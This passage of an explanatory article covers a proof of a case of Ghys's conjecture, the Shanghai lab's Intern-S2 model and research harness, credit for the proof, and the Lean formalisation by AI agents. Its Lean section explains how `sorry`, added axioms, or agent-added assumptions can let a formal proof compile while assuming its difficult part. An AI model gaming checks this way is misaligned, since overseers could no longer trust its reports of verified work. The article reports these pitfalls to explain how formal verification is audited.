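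In codimension one, the volume bound rules this out because the Jacobian has only one contracting factor. On M, the product of the contraction of Y and the strongest expansion is 0.268 × 13.928, or 3.732, even though f preserves volume and its Jacobian is 1. The two other contractions, 0.072 and 0.268, account for the difference, so the volume bound does not rule out a stretch on M.

The construction in the first step fails even earlier, because it requires E^u to be holomorphic, which is false on M. If E^u is holomorphic, the invariant connection may still not exist. Zhang notes that pulling back a connection normally involves conjugating by the matrix Qₙ, and that this conjugation cancels on a line bundle because numbers commute. For example, on a bundle of rank two with contraction rates of 0.9 and 0.2, conjugation can enlarge one entry of the correction by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 per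 step. Tangent arrows contract only by a factor of 0.9 per step, which is too little to compensate, so the series of corrections need not converge.

### Holomorphic directions on a nilmanifold

Theorem 1.2 has no condition on codimension, but it requires X to be homeomorphic to a torus. Removing the bars from the group law above isolates the difficulty with nilmanifolds. The same lattice and six factors still work, and the stable arrow becomes (0, 1, x), which varies holomorphically, so both invariant directions are now holomorphic on a space that is not a torus.

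The proof of Theorem 1.2 splits each deck transformation into a stable and an unstable part, and on a torus both parts are translations. Here the deck transformations are left multiplications. In the first three coordinates, left multiplication by (0, β, 0) is

(x, y, z) → (x, y + β, z).

Its stable part has to move each point along its own stable leaf, so it is

(x, y, z) → (x, y + β, z + βx).

This is right multiplication by (0, β, 0), and no left multiplication has the same effect. Taking limits of such parts, as the proof does, therefore doesn't directly show that all left multiplications are holomorphic, which one would need on an unknown manifold with this topology. Zhang poses the classification of such manifolds, with both directions holomorphic, as a natural question.

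### The open cases

The smallest open case of Ghys's conjecture is a complex fourfold with a 2 + 2 splitting. If the fourfold is projective and both directions are holomorphic, Cantat's theorem settles it. Without such hypotheses, even the topology of the fourfold is unknown.

A holomorphic Anosov diffeomorphism of a nonstandard complex torus would disprove the conjecture. Zhang expects that none exists, and existing theorems already restrict what one could be like. By Theorem A, E^s and E^u would both have complex dimension at least two, so the torus would have complex dimension at least four. By Theorem 1.2, at least one of them would be non-holomorphic. The conjugacy with a linear map could not be bi-Lipschitz, by the theorem Zhang proved in June.

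The June paper also settles some cases of higher codimension when there is more than one map. Take the numbers p + q√2 + r√3 + s√6, with p, q, r and s Gaussian integers. Multiplication by 1 + √2 and multiplication by 2 + √3 act on the four coefficients, giving two commuting automorphisms of C⁴/Z[i]⁴, each with a 2 + 2 splitting. Suppose that two commuting holomorphic maps act on a manifold X homeomorphic to the real eight-dimensional torus, and that these automorphisms are their linear models. Then X is a complex torus, and a single biholomorphic conjugacy turns both maps into their models. The proof uses a theorem of Federico Rodriguez Hertz and Zhiren Wang, which shows that the conjugacy is smooth when the action has no "rank-one factor". This condition holds here because every combination of the two maps, apart from the identity, is ergodic (it preserves no division of the torus into two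 parts of positive volume). No such argument is available for a single map.

The real Anosov–Smale conjecture is open as well. *On the Absence of Anosov Factors for DA Local Diffeomorphisms* (September 2026) lists no known cases beyond those of Franks, Newhouse and Manning. The classification is complete, however, for maps that expand every direction.

Neither conjecture would settle the other. A proof of the real conjecture would determine the topology of X in every codimension, but X might still have a nonstandard complex structure. A proof of the holomorphic conjecture would not cover most real Anosov maps, because they preserve no complex structure. Zhang points out that a perturbation can be arbitrarily small, along with its first derivatives, and still create a periodic point where the derivative of the return map has a real eigenvalue of multiplicity one. A holomorphic map cannot have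 such a point, because if v is an eigenvector for a real eigenvalue, then so is iv.

The remaining cases of both conjectures appear to have remained open through early December 2026. Recent progress on the real side concerns large groups of maps. *On the classification of volume-preserving Anosov actions by higher-rank lattices* (November 2026) studies volume-preserving group actions in which at least one element acts as an Anosov diffeomorphism. The groups include lattices in SL(n, R), the group of real n × n matrices of determinant 1. In this setting, the dynamics determine the infra-nilmanifold structure of the space. Whether they also do so for a single Anosov map is still a longstanding question, according to the paper.

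## How Zhang and Xu worked with Intern-S2

The main ideas behind Theorem A took shape while Zhang was a visiting scholar at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to the paper's acknowledgements. Zhang worked there with Xu and an internal version of Intern-S2. The paper describes this work in only a few sentences, so most of the detail comes from the Chinese press. In October 2026 several newspapers and websites printed the same figures in nearly the same words, evidently from material supplied by the laboratory and Great Bay University, so their agreement does little to confirm the figures. 刘 (2026), in *国产大模型攻克世界级数学难题，AI正在改写数学研究*, also interviewed Xu, Zhang and Haiteng Zhao, a researcher at the laboratory, and these interviews are the best evidence of how the work went.

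### The published models

*Intern-S1* (2025), a technical report by the laboratory, describes the first model in the series. Anyone can download the model, which has 241 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It is a "mixture-of-experts" model, so it uses only some of its parameters, about 28 billion, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The laboratory started from Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and added a network of 6 billion parameters for reading images. It then continued the training on 5 trillion tokens of text, more than 2.5 trillion of them scientific. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on more than a thousand kinds of task, adjusting the parameters according to how the model's answers scored.

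The laboratory added the extra scientific text mainly to improve open models in fields such as chemistry and materials science, where they lagged far behind. It counted mathematics and coding among the popular fields in which open models had already advanced quickly.

Intern-S1 nevertheless became known for mathematics. In 2025 the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, the national competition for secondary-school students, included a test for AI models for the first time. The organisers invited three Chinese models, gave them the same time as the students and marked their answers to the same standard. *中国科学家用中国大模型，攻克世界级数学难题* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Intern-S1 came first with 102 points, above the 78 needed for a gold medal.

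An olympiad problem has a known solution that a strong student can write down in a few hours, whereas nobody knew whether Ghys's conjecture was true in dimension three. But the olympiad result brought Xu and the laboratory together, according to 黄 (2026) in *中国科学家首次用中国大模型攻克世界级数学难题*, an article that originated with Great Bay University. Xu saw promise in the model, and the laboratory wanted to move from competition problems to research problems, partly because harder problems would force the model to improve.

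Two more generations followed within a year. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report from March, presents a model on the scale of a trillion parameters. In August the laboratory described its successor in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026). The main preview model has 397 billion parameters, and a smaller one has 35 billion. The new training material included scientific documents as page images, so that the model could also learn from equations, tables and layout. For documents that mix text and images, the laboratory concentrated on the life sciences, chemistry and materials science.

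The preview's reinforcement learning shows why research problems are hard to train on. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a checker marks them. An answer's score is its own mark minus the average mark of the others. If two out of eight answers are right, each right answer scores 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each wrong one scores −2/7, or about −0.29. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If all eight get the same mark, every score is zero and the laboratory replaces the group. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves, and at first most research problems are like this.

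The laboratory later found a way to train the model on such problems, according to *上海AI实验室“书生-S2”大模型进入前沿数学研究流程*, the most detailed report on the project, from the technology news site 雷峰网. The laboratory had the model work on them inside a larger software system, which could solve some problems that the model could not solve directly, and then trained the model to match what the system had achieved. The report does not give the number of problems or the success rate.

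### The internal version and its harness

In the declaration of AI use, Zhang describes the model as "an internal version of Intern-S2". The laboratory appears to have published no technical report on this version. The publicly available preview is presumably closely related, but readers cannot determine from its report how large the internal model was, what texts it was trained on, or how it differed from the preview. The amount of computing used for the proof is not public either.

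雷峰网 gives only an outline of how the laboratory trained Intern-S2. The laboratory collected hard problems from mathematical papers, along with what it calls reliable ways of checking the answers, and trained the model to keep long chains of reasoning on course and correct its own mistakes. On IMO-Proof and AdvancedMathBench, two sets of problems that require long and rigorous arguments, Intern-S2 led the open models overall and beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on some measures. A numerical answer is easy to check, but a proof needs a judge that can find gaps in an argument, and the laboratory has not described the one it used.

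Xu helped to choose some of the model's training texts. Xu also told 刘 about advising on benchmarks and other goals for the model. It would be useful to know whether the texts included earlier papers by Xu and Zhang, such as the one from June 2026 on bi-Lipschitz conjugacies, or unpublished notes on the problem. If they did, some of the model's suggestions may have been less independent than they seemed.

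A harness is the software around a model. It selects what the model works on next, records what the model has written, and passes the relevant parts back to the model. For the preview, the laboratory used harnesses such as Claude Code, a program for writing software, and drew on public collections of about 215,000 coding and terminal tasks. For research mathematics, Xu and the laboratory built a harness together. According to 朱, Xu tested the model and the harness on real research questions, pointed out their shortcomings, and took them through several rounds of repair.

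The harness organises the work as a graph in which each node is a problem and each edge leads from a problem to one of the smaller problems the system has divided it into. The labels in the real graph are not public, but Zhang's finished proof can illustrate the structure. A node for Theorem A might have edges to nodes for Theorems 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The node for Theorem 1.3 might then lead to one problem about constructing the form θ and another about estimating antiholomorphic derivatives.

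In a caption to the laboratory's picture of the graph, 雷峰网 explains that the edges show only how problems were divided. When the system works on a node, it can use everything written earlier anywhere in the graph, so an idea from an abandoned branch can help in another. The graph also contains failed attempts, so the number of nodes is a poor guide to the length or difficulty of the final proof.

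A single answer from the model could hardly have filled the long reports that Xu and Zhang received. During the preview's reinforcement learning, each answer was limited to 65,536 tokens, or about 130 pages at 500 tokens a page, which is a low estimate for mathematics. Their first report was 400 pages long. The internal version may have had a higher limit, but a system that divides the problem and collects many answers can exceed any such limit.

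### From Avila to the first report

Xu started working on the problem long before the collaboration. Xu and Artur Avila, a Fields Medallist and Xu's former supervisor, studied the three-dimensional case but found no workable approach. Xu and Zhang then proved their theorem on maps with a central direction. 雷峰网 calls this a partial and only weakly related result, which is fair because those maps are not Anosov.

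Xu and the laboratory began to train models together in early 2026, and Xu became a visiting scholar there in March. For several months they mainly improved the model and its harness. Zhang's paper on bi-Lipschitz conjugacies dates from June, shortly before the model was used in this part of the work, and shows how much progress Zhang had made by then.

At the end of July, the team thought the model might be good enough to achieve something and began large-scale tests on a variety of mathematical problems to see how deep and wide its reasoning went. Xu noticed that the system was getting stronger, also gave it the Ghys conjecture, and told 刘 that some of its key responses were very different from earlier ones. Yicai Global dates the start of the exploration to August. According to 雷峰网, that was also when the laboratory had a version of the model and harness that could break problems down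 repeatedly and on a large scale.

The first round of reasoning on the three-dimensional case produced a 400-page report. According to 黄, Xu then invited Zhang to join as a visiting scholar. Zhang had long been stuck on a few key points and asked the model about them at the laboratory.

Zhang told 刘 that the model has broader knowledge across fields than a person does, and that it produced quite a few ideas from differential geometry that Zhang did not know well. Differential geometry uses calculus to study curved spaces, and its standard tools include connections and curvature.

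The first step of the published proof, with its invariant flat connection, uses these same tools. Zhang's papers of 2023 and June 2026 took other approaches, so the model may have suggested this one. That would fit Zhang's remark, but neither Zhang nor the laboratory has said which ideas came from the model or where Zhang had been stuck.

### Seven batches of derivations

The first report contained some very stimulating ideas and others that led nowhere, Zhang told 刘, and people had to sort them and give the model further hints. Xu and Zhang read the output, decided which approaches were worth following, and passed their judgements and hunches back as instructions for the next round. The system then tried many branches at once. Intern-S2 completed seven successive batches in this way. The graph grew from 15 nodes to 389, and the derivations ran to about a thousand pages in all. (Yicai Global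 writes "thousands of pages", but the Chinese reports consistently give about a thousand.)

If the total was close to a thousand pages and includes the first report, that report made up about two-fifths of it, and the later batches averaged only about a hundred pages each. The later batches may have been shorter because Xu and Zhang were directing the system to narrower questions. But these are round numbers, and the laboratory has not published the length of each batch.

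The laboratory also says the output included dozens of entirely new lines of argument. The paper and the Lean code are public, but the reports on the collaboration mention no release of the derivations or the dialogues, so readers cannot tell how many of the arguments were correct, new to specialists, or merely variations on each other. Several reports quote leading international scholars in the field as praising a depth of thought "far beyond expectations", but do not name them.

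The paper's references begin on page 18, and the proofs of the three theorems take up about twelve pages. So Zhang and Xu kept or rewrote roughly one page for every eighty that the system produced. This ratio exaggerates how much was useless, since machine output is repetitive and even a failed attempt can show where an obstacle lies. It also leaves out the work of turning a promising idea into a proof. According to 刘, the method for the hard points took shape over several rounds of selection and hints, until the team could piece together a complete argument.

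According to the declaration in the paper, Zhang independently verified all the mathematical arguments and takes full responsibility for them. The arguments needed checking because a wrong argument from a language model may look just as polished as a right one. A team at Peking University later confirmed the main theorems in Lean.

The paper was posted on 29 September, about two months after the tests in late July. 上观新闻's *国产AI闯入前沿数学，不止于解题* (2026) quotes Xu, who was astonished by how the AI had grown and enjoyed the whole process.

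### Xie's attempt with GPT-6

Junyi Xie, a professor at Peking University and an invited speaker at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, also tried to prove the conjecture with a language model. Both 赵 and 雷峰网 report that Xie used OpenAI's GPT-6 before Zhang's paper appeared, but found no proof. 雷峰网 also quotes an unnamed speaker as saying that this confirms the unique value of Intern-S2.

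Xie's attempt is some evidence that the problem was hard for the models of 2026, even when an expert used them, but much weaker evidence that Intern-S2 is better at mathematics than GPT-6. Zhang and Xu had a harness designed for research mathematics, weeks of repeated exchanges, and years of experience with this problem. The reports do not give the version of GPT-6 that Xie used, how long the attempt lasted, or whether Xie had several copies of the model work together. Any of these differences might explain the different results.

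It is also unclear how much Xie knew of Zhang's approach at the time. Zhang thanks Xie for comments on the problem and on the first version of the paper, so the two were in contact, but the date of the GPT-6 attempt is not public. Comparing the models would require running both in the same harness with the same hints from Zhang, preferably on more than one problem.

### Authorship and credit

Most press reports credit the proof to "Xu's team". 盛's report for the state broadcaster does not mention Zhang, and Yicai Global writes of a team led by Xu. 赵, 朱 and 雷峰网 introduce Zhang, the paper's author, as a student of Xu, but Zhang was by then a postdoctoral researcher in Stockholm.

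Zhang is the paper's only author. In the acknowledgements, Zhang thanks Xu for continued discussions of the question and for arranging the stay at the laboratory, and adds that the two were already considering the question while they completed their joint paper. Since Xu was a coauthor of that paper, Zhang's sole authorship of this one is presumably deliberate, though neither has explained it in the published interviews.

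These two versions of events can both be true. Xu started the collaboration, helped to develop the model and the harness, gave the system the problem and brought in Zhang. A newspaper might reasonably call this leading a team. In mathematics, however, an author is usually someone who contributed to the theorems and proofs and can answer for them, so directing a project is not enough by itself. The word "team" also covers the laboratory's engineers, without whom the model would not exist. Zhang thanks them as "the Intern team" and names only Bowen Zhou, the laboratory's director.

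Intern-S2 is not an author, but Zhang declares that it assisted "in developing the mathematical ideas and arguments" through multiple rounds of dialogue. 盛 describes a neater division of labour, in which the AI carried out long derivations while the researchers set the direction and picked out effective ideas. That account omits the ideas from differential geometry that the model gave Zhang. Xu and Zhang, in turn, gave the model hunches as well as verdicts. An idea may well have started as a hint from Zhang, come back from the model in a different form, and entered the proof only after Zhang had corrected it.

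The public record does not show who first thought of the invariant connection or of using total volume to control the curvature. It also does not show who saw that a deck transformation splits into a stable and an unstable part, or who found the nilmanifold on which neither direction is holomorphic. Each of these ideas could have come from Zhang, the model, a conversation with Xu, or some combination of them. Lean checks whether a step is valid but does not record who thought of it.

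Xu's part in the mathematics is equally hard to measure. 赵 and 雷峰网 report that Xu and Zhang together spotted the key openings in the first report. If Xu pointed to the approach that worked, that was a substantial contribution, but these accounts do not identify the openings or separate Xu's suggestions from Zhang's. Crediting the model is also difficult because it is unclear which of its abilities came from general training, which from the harness, and which from Xu's months of advice on both.

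The dialogues could settle some of these questions. If the laboratory published them with dates, other mathematicians could see where the connection argument first appeared and what Zhang had asked just before. They might also find where the model had taken an idea from an existing paper. In a talk that month on AI proofs in general (*菲尔兹奖得主邓煜谈AI数学证明*), 邓 (2026) called for a traceable way to record such contributions.

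### Would the method work in other fields?

The laboratory presents the proof as a test of a new way to do research, in which the system explores, experts judge, results accumulate, and feedback corrects the next round. It contrasts this with traditional mathematics, which in its view depends on long exploration by individual geniuses. The laboratory argues that others can copy this method in any basic science with a huge space of possible ideas and few experts. It plans to package the tools for reuse on Duanyan, its platform for scientific discovery, and to apply them first in disciplines whose problems have a similar mathematical structure.

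There is good reason to think that the model helped with the Ghys conjecture itself. Zhang had been stuck for years and finished about two months after the model improved. Zhang also has no obvious motive to exaggerate the model's part, since crediting it with ideas reduces Zhang's own credit. But it is impossible to say how long the proof would have taken without the model. The June paper shows that Zhang was already making progress, and Zhang also had regular discussions with Xu during those two months.

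It is much less certain that the method would work on other problems, even in mathematics. In late July the team tested the system on a variety of questions, including the Ghys conjecture, but the reports do not include its results on the others. Progress on most of them would be much stronger evidence that the method works more widely than a single theorem is, while failure on nearly all of them would suggest that the Ghys conjecture was unusually well suited to it.

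There are reasons to think it was. Ghys's theorems had left the main gaps well defined, and two people who knew those gaps in detail were available to read the output. The old method also depended less on solitary genius than the laboratory suggests, since the final proof relies directly on results by Ghys, Franks, Manning, Bochner and Montgomery.

The laboratory recommends the method for fields with few experts, but in this case it took a lot of expert time. Haiteng Zhao told 刘 that a person can give only so many hours a year to one problem, whereas AI with enough computing power can do the same amount of thinking in a day. This makes derivations faster to write, but does less to speed up reading them. Someone who understood the problem still had to go through several hundred pages, tell promising approaches from dead ends, and explain the difference to the system. In a field with only two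 or three such people, the model could produce output much faster than they could judge it, unless it also became reliable at judging its own work.

Another advantage mathematics has over most sciences is that a proof contains everything needed to check it, so a mistake wastes only the time it takes to find. This helps in training, where a checker can mark thousands of answers, and again at the end, when the author or a program like Lean can examine every line. In chemistry or biology, reasoning may be internally consistent and still be wrong about the world, so checking it takes an experiment, which can last months and may give an ambiguous answer. In those fields, the system would explore for longer before anything corrected it.

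雷峰网 quotes Zhou's broader rule that the older and more basic a problem is, the more AI can speed up work on it. It gives the Ghys conjecture as an example, alongside protein folding and work on antibodies. AI was already contributing in these cases, so they cannot show how often it fails to help with old and basic problems.

Xu told Liu that solving such a problem is valuable because it produces new methods and tools, and that nobody should expect applications within a month or two. The paper contains the arguments that Zhang kept. If the dozens of others are as new as the laboratory believes, they could help mathematicians with the open 2 + 2 case, but the laboratory would have to release them first.

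## How the proof was checked in Lean

A Peking University team led by Bin Dong and Ruochuan Liu verified the proof by translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every logical step. Zhang notes that the translation covers Theorem A, Theorems 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and the results from Ghys's 1995 paper that they use. Two team members, Jiedong Jiang and Bin Wu, did the translation with SHEAF, an open-source system of AI agents that the team had built.

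### From a statement to a checked proof

Every object in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type ℕ of natural numbers, and the cat map has the type of functions from the torus to itself. A statement is also a type, and the objects of that type are its proofs. To prove a theorem in Lean, one constructs an object whose type is the theorem's statement. Checking the proof means checking the object's type, which a computer can do.

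For example, a simple fact about conjugacies is that if h ∘ f = g ∘ h, then h carries every fixed point of f to a fixed point of g. One can write this in Lean as follows.

```lean
theorem fixed_point_of_conjugacy {X Y : Type}
    (f : X → X) (g : Y → Y) (h : X → Y)
    (hconj : ∀ x, h (f x) = g (h x))
    (p : X) (hp : f p = p) :
    g (h p) = h p :=
  (hconj p).symm.trans (congrArg h hp)
```

The brackets introduce two spaces, three maps, a point p and two assumptions. The assumption `hconj` is that h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every x, and `hp` is that f(p) = p. The next-to-last line is the conclusion, g(h(p)) = h(p).

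The last line is the proof, an object built from the two assumptions. Applying `hconj` to p gives h(f(p)) = g(h(p)), and `symm` swaps the two sides of this equation. `congrArg` applies h to both sides of f(p) = p, which gives h(f(p)) = h(p). `trans` then joins the two equations into g(h(p)) = h(f(p)) = h(p).

Lean's kernel, the small trusted program that checks proofs, computes the type of this last line and compares it with the conclusion. Without `symm`, the right side of the first equation would no longer match the left side of the second, and the kernel would reject the proof.

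People seldom write proof objects directly. They usually write short commands called tactics, as do AI agents. Tactics tell Lean to rewrite an equation or search the library for a suitable lemma, and Lean builds the proof object from them. Even if a tactic is badly designed or an agent guesses wildly, the kernel rejects any false step because it checks the finished object, however it was produced. This is why mathematicians can rely on hundreds of thousands of lines of proof that no human has read.

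A file can still compile without proving what it seems to prove. The word `sorry` can replace a missing proof, and Lean gives only a warning. An author can also declare any statement to be an axiom, and the kernel then accepts it without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including `sorryAx`, which indicates a missing proof.

Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. One makes equivalent statements equal. Another makes related elements equal in a quotient, so that, for example, two points of C^d that differ by a lattice vector become the same point of the torus. The third is a form of the axiom of choice.

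For the largest proofs, mathematicians also guard against a bug in the kernel itself. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the language model Claude, in more than 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that the Lean community ran the proof through several kernels and that the theorems in its main file depend only on the three standard axioms.

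### The theorems that Zhang cites

If a written proof cites a result from an earlier paper, the Lean version must also include a formal proof of that result for the kernel to check, unless one is already in mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics that nearly all Lean projects build on.

Mathlib contained little about Anosov maps. The *Anosov–Bowen shadowing lemma*, a Lean benchmark problem from June 2026, states that every approximate orbit of such a map has a true orbit close to it. The problem is set in ordinary flat space because mathlib did not yet package the necessary tools for smooth manifolds and their tangent spaces. Jiang and Wu could not restrict themselves to flat space, because Theorem A is about compact complex manifolds.

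Some formalisers do not prove the results that a paper cites. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) present Theo, a system that normally declares these results as axioms and links each one to its source. They compare this to peer review, since referees check a paper but seldom its references. Two of the seven research papers they formalised ended up needing no axioms beyond Lean's own.

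雷峰网 reports that the Peking University team also formalised many of the published results on which Zhang's paper depends. When the library lacked a cited result, they had to either formalise its proof or find another route from results already there, according to the same report. The paper relies on Ghys for a large share of these results, including the proof that E^u is holomorphic and the entire theorem on surfaces, which Zhang uses for the case d = 2 of Theorem 1.1.

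Another route can be much shorter when the cited theorem is more general than the proof requires. Zhang uses the Bochner–Montgomery theorem only to show that Φ_v(p) varies smoothly with v, where Φ_v is the holomorphic map that corresponds to translation by v. An averaging argument would do the same job. Let ρ be a smooth function on V that vanishes outside a small ball around 0 and has integral 1. In local coordinates near p, put

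M(q) = ∫ ρ(w) · Φ_w(q) dw.

M is an average of holomorphic maps close to the identity, so it is itself holomorphic and close to the identity, and it has a holomorphic inverse near p. Since Φ_w ∘ Φ_v = Φ_(w+v),

M(Φ_v(p)) = ∫ ρ(w) · Φ_(w+v)(p) dw = ∫ ρ(u − v) · Φ_u(p) du.

In the last integral, v appears only inside ρ, which is smooth, so the integral is a smooth function of v. Applying the inverse of M shows that Φ_v(p) is smooth in v for small v, and the group law extends this to all v. Formalising this argument requires basic facts about integrals and holomorphic functions, but no general theory of transformation groups.

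The theorem of Hsiang and Shaneson, which Ghys uses to recognise the torus, looks harder to formalise because its proof relies on surgery theory, a large branch of topology. However, the theorem may be avoidable. Every stable leaf in the universal cover meets every unstable leaf exactly once, so the method of Franks can probably produce the conjugacy directly, and with it the homeomorphism to a torus.

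Neither Zhang nor 雷峰网 specifies, for each cited theorem, whether the team proved it or avoided it. But the code is public, and Lean tracks every assumption. If the team had assumed the Franks–Manning theorem without proving it, for example, it would appear either in the list of axioms for Theorem A or among the assumptions in the formal statement.

### How SHEAF divides the work

SHEAF starts from the target theorem and works down. Several agents extract the propositions and definitions from the paper and arrange them in a graph that links each result to the results it uses. They continue until every branch ends in something mathlib already contains. For this paper, one branch would run from Theorem A through Theorem 1.1 to the curvature estimate, and then to the change-of-variables formula for integrals. The graph must not contain loops, since a loop would be a circular argument.

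Such a graph allows many agents to work at once. As soon as the formal statement of a lemma is fixed, one agent can prove it while another uses it, with `sorry` standing in for the missing proof. But the pieces may not fit together. If one agent defines a holomorphic line bundle by its charts and another by its sections, the second cannot use the first's results until somebody proves the definitions equivalent. According to 雷峰网, the team therefore tracked the statement and proof of every node, and whether the node had been pruned, which presumably means removed as unnecessary.

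Jiang and Wu said the whole process took about five days, with up to 100 agents running at the same time, and produced about 550,000 lines of Lean. If all 100 had worked throughout, they would have averaged about 1,100 lines each per day.

The team had just finished a similar project, a formal proof of the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which it announced on 28 September, the day before Zhang posted the paper. Grigori Perelman had proved the conjecture in 2002 and 2003. According to the announcement, FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), the team mainly followed a book of more than 500 pages by John Morgan and Gang Tian, and mathematicians and agents did most of the work within half a month. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*, Dong and colleagues (2026) write that mathematicians prepared a detailed plan of the proof and fixed formal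 statements for its main milestones. The agents could then work on different milestones in parallel, and the mathematicians could see where the agents were stuck and help with the mathematics.

### Size and speed

The formalisation comes to about 30,000 lines of code for each page of Zhang's paper. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents to formalise twenty papers on mathematical optimisation, totalling 411 pages, in 110,910 lines, or about 270 lines a page. Zhang's proofs are terse, but terseness can't explain a hundredfold difference, so most of it must come from the background mathematics. Bai and colleagues first formalised part of a textbook as a separate library, which their count leaves out, whereas the Peking University figure apparently includes everything that mathlib lacked.

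In 2026, Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., also took five days to help complete a Lean translation of a proof, but a group of mathematicians had been working on that translation since 2024, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*. The proof, for which Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal, establishes the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Gauss then moved on to the proof for dimension 24, working directly from the original paper. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) gives the length of the code for the sphere packing proofs as about 200,000 lines, less than half the length of the code for Zhang's theorem.

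Both projects are small compared with formalising the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Mathematicians published the original proof across hundreds of papers. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) reports that dozens of agents run by the company Axiom Math formalised it in 24 days, in about 43.1 million lines. That is around 1.8 million lines a day, sixteen times the rate for Zhang's theorem, but line counts are a crude measure because agents often write long proofs where a person would find a short one.

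The agents also found a nearly forty-year-old gap in the published classification. A formalisation can repair such gaps, so it proves the theorem but does not guarantee that every sentence of the original paper is correct. 雷峰网 mentions no gap in Zhang's or Ghys's proof.

### Does the formal statement mean what the paper says?

Lean's kernel checks that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but it cannot check that these are the assumptions and conclusion the mathematician had in mind. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor (2026) give this as the reason for learning to read Lean in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues add that no mechanical test can settle whether the formal statement matches the intended one, because the intended one is in ordinary language.

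Lean's kernel does not check whether a name fits the statement it labels. The example above has an assumption called `hconj` but never requires h to be invertible, so h need not be a conjugacy. The theorem is still true, and is more general than its name suggests.

Theorem A is easy to formalise incorrectly. Its statement in the paper refers to "a compact complex manifold", without the word "connected". Read literally, it is false, because two separate copies of a complex torus, each with the same linear map, satisfy the assumptions but are not a torus. Zhang's definition of an Anosov diffeomorphism, a page earlier, applies only to connected manifolds, so a formaliser has to add that condition to the theorem. The formal statement also has to require the manifold to be Hausdorff, meaning that any two distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods, because Mathlib's definition of a manifold does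 not. Otherwise, a complex torus with its origin doubled would be another counterexample.

Mistakes of this sort make the statement too strong, and people usually find them because a false statement can't be proved. Mistakes that make the statement too weak are more dangerous. If someone had added transitivity to the assumptions of Theorem 1.1, for example, the kernel would have accepted the proof, but for d ≥ 3 the result would only have been Ghys's theorem of 1995.

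A one-character error in the formal statement could make the theorem vacuous. Mathlib's function for the dimension of a space takes the number system as an input, so "complex dimension one" and "real dimension one" differ only in whether that input is ℂ or ℝ. With ℝ in place of ℂ, no map would satisfy the assumption, because E^s and E^u always have even real dimension here. Any conclusion would then follow from the assumption, and Lean would still accept the proof.

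Definitions need the same scrutiny. Zhang's definition requires a continuous splitting into E^s and E^u, and some number of steps k after which f has shortened all stable arrows and lengthened all unstable ones at every point. On a compact space, continuity turns these separate inequalities into a single rate that holds everywhere. The definition in Lean's benchmark problem omits continuity but requires uniform constants. Either version works, but a formaliser who used Zhang's inequalities without continuity would lose the argument for a uniform rate.

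Formal statements differ in meaning from the original paper often enough to matter. All twenty projects of Bai and colleagues compiled with no `sorry`. Four specialists, two per paper, then compared the 494 formal items with the papers and found that 21 (about 4%) did not match. The errors were concentrated in seven papers, and in the worst of these a quarter of the items were wrong. In one case the formal version assumed key facts that the paper had derived. Bai and colleagues let their agents add an assumption after repeated attempts at a proof had failed. This can be the right way to fill a gap in the paper, but it can also mean assuming the difficult part of the proof.

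Agents can catch some of these errors. Theo tests each new definition by trying to prove familiar facts about it, much as programmers test a function on inputs with known outputs. For a definition of Anosov diffeomorphisms, one could try to prove that the cat matrix on C²/Z[i]² satisfies it and that the identity map does not. Theo also removes the comments from the Lean code, since they might give away the intended meaning, and has one model translate the code back into English. Another model then compares the translation with the original. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues still had human experts examine the final versions.

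For Zhang's theorem, Jiang and Wu themselves checked that the Lean statement matched the original. Zhang credits them with both the formalisation and the human verification of the final theorem, while 雷峰网 writes that experts, whom it does not name, confirmed the match for all four main theorems. If these experts were only Jiang and Wu, the same people supervised the translation and checked its meaning, and they could have overlooked the same ambiguity twice. A second reading by specialists in complex dynamics would be useful and would take far less time than refereeing the proof.

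To check Theorem A, such a reader can ignore nearly all of the 550,000 lines and read only the theorem's formal statement and the definitions it uses, such as those of a complex torus and an Anosov diffeomorphism. Theorem A would still be proved even if the formal version of Theorem 1.3 were badly worded, because the kernel has checked that the final statement follows from the intermediate ones as they are written in Lean. Anyone who wants to use Theorem 1.2 separately, for example for a fourfold with a 2 + 2 splitting, also needs to read the formal version of that theorem.

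## The claim to be first, and other AI proofs of 2026

The Shanghai AI Laboratory announced the proof on 15 October, calling it the first time that Chinese scientists had used a Chinese large model to solve a world-class mathematical problem. The business newspaper 每日经济新闻 took the sentence from the laboratory's official social media account that morning, and 凤凰网科技 carried it an hour later. Great Bay University used the same sentence in its own account of the proof, which 黄 republished in the afternoon.

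Other reports changed the claim slightly. 赵 added "reportedly", and 雷峰网 attributed the claim to unnamed people in the industry. 盛 presented it as a first for the country, without giving a source. The English version from Yicai Global said "a domestic AI model has solved" the problem. That leaves out the scientists and overstates what Intern-S2 did, since Xu and Zhang sorted its ideas over several rounds and Zhang takes responsibility for the finished proof.

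None of these reports names an outside mathematician who endorses the claim. 雷峰网 quotes Junyi Xie, but only on the problem itself. Xie considers it important for the study of rigidity in complex dynamics, and very difficult because even its real counterpart is completely open. Zhang does not claim priority in the paper.

### How much the wording excludes

The word "solve" is accurate for dimension three, although the general conjecture is still open. The description "Chinese scientists" is also fair. Zhang works in Stockholm but studied at Peking University and developed the main ideas in Shanghai.

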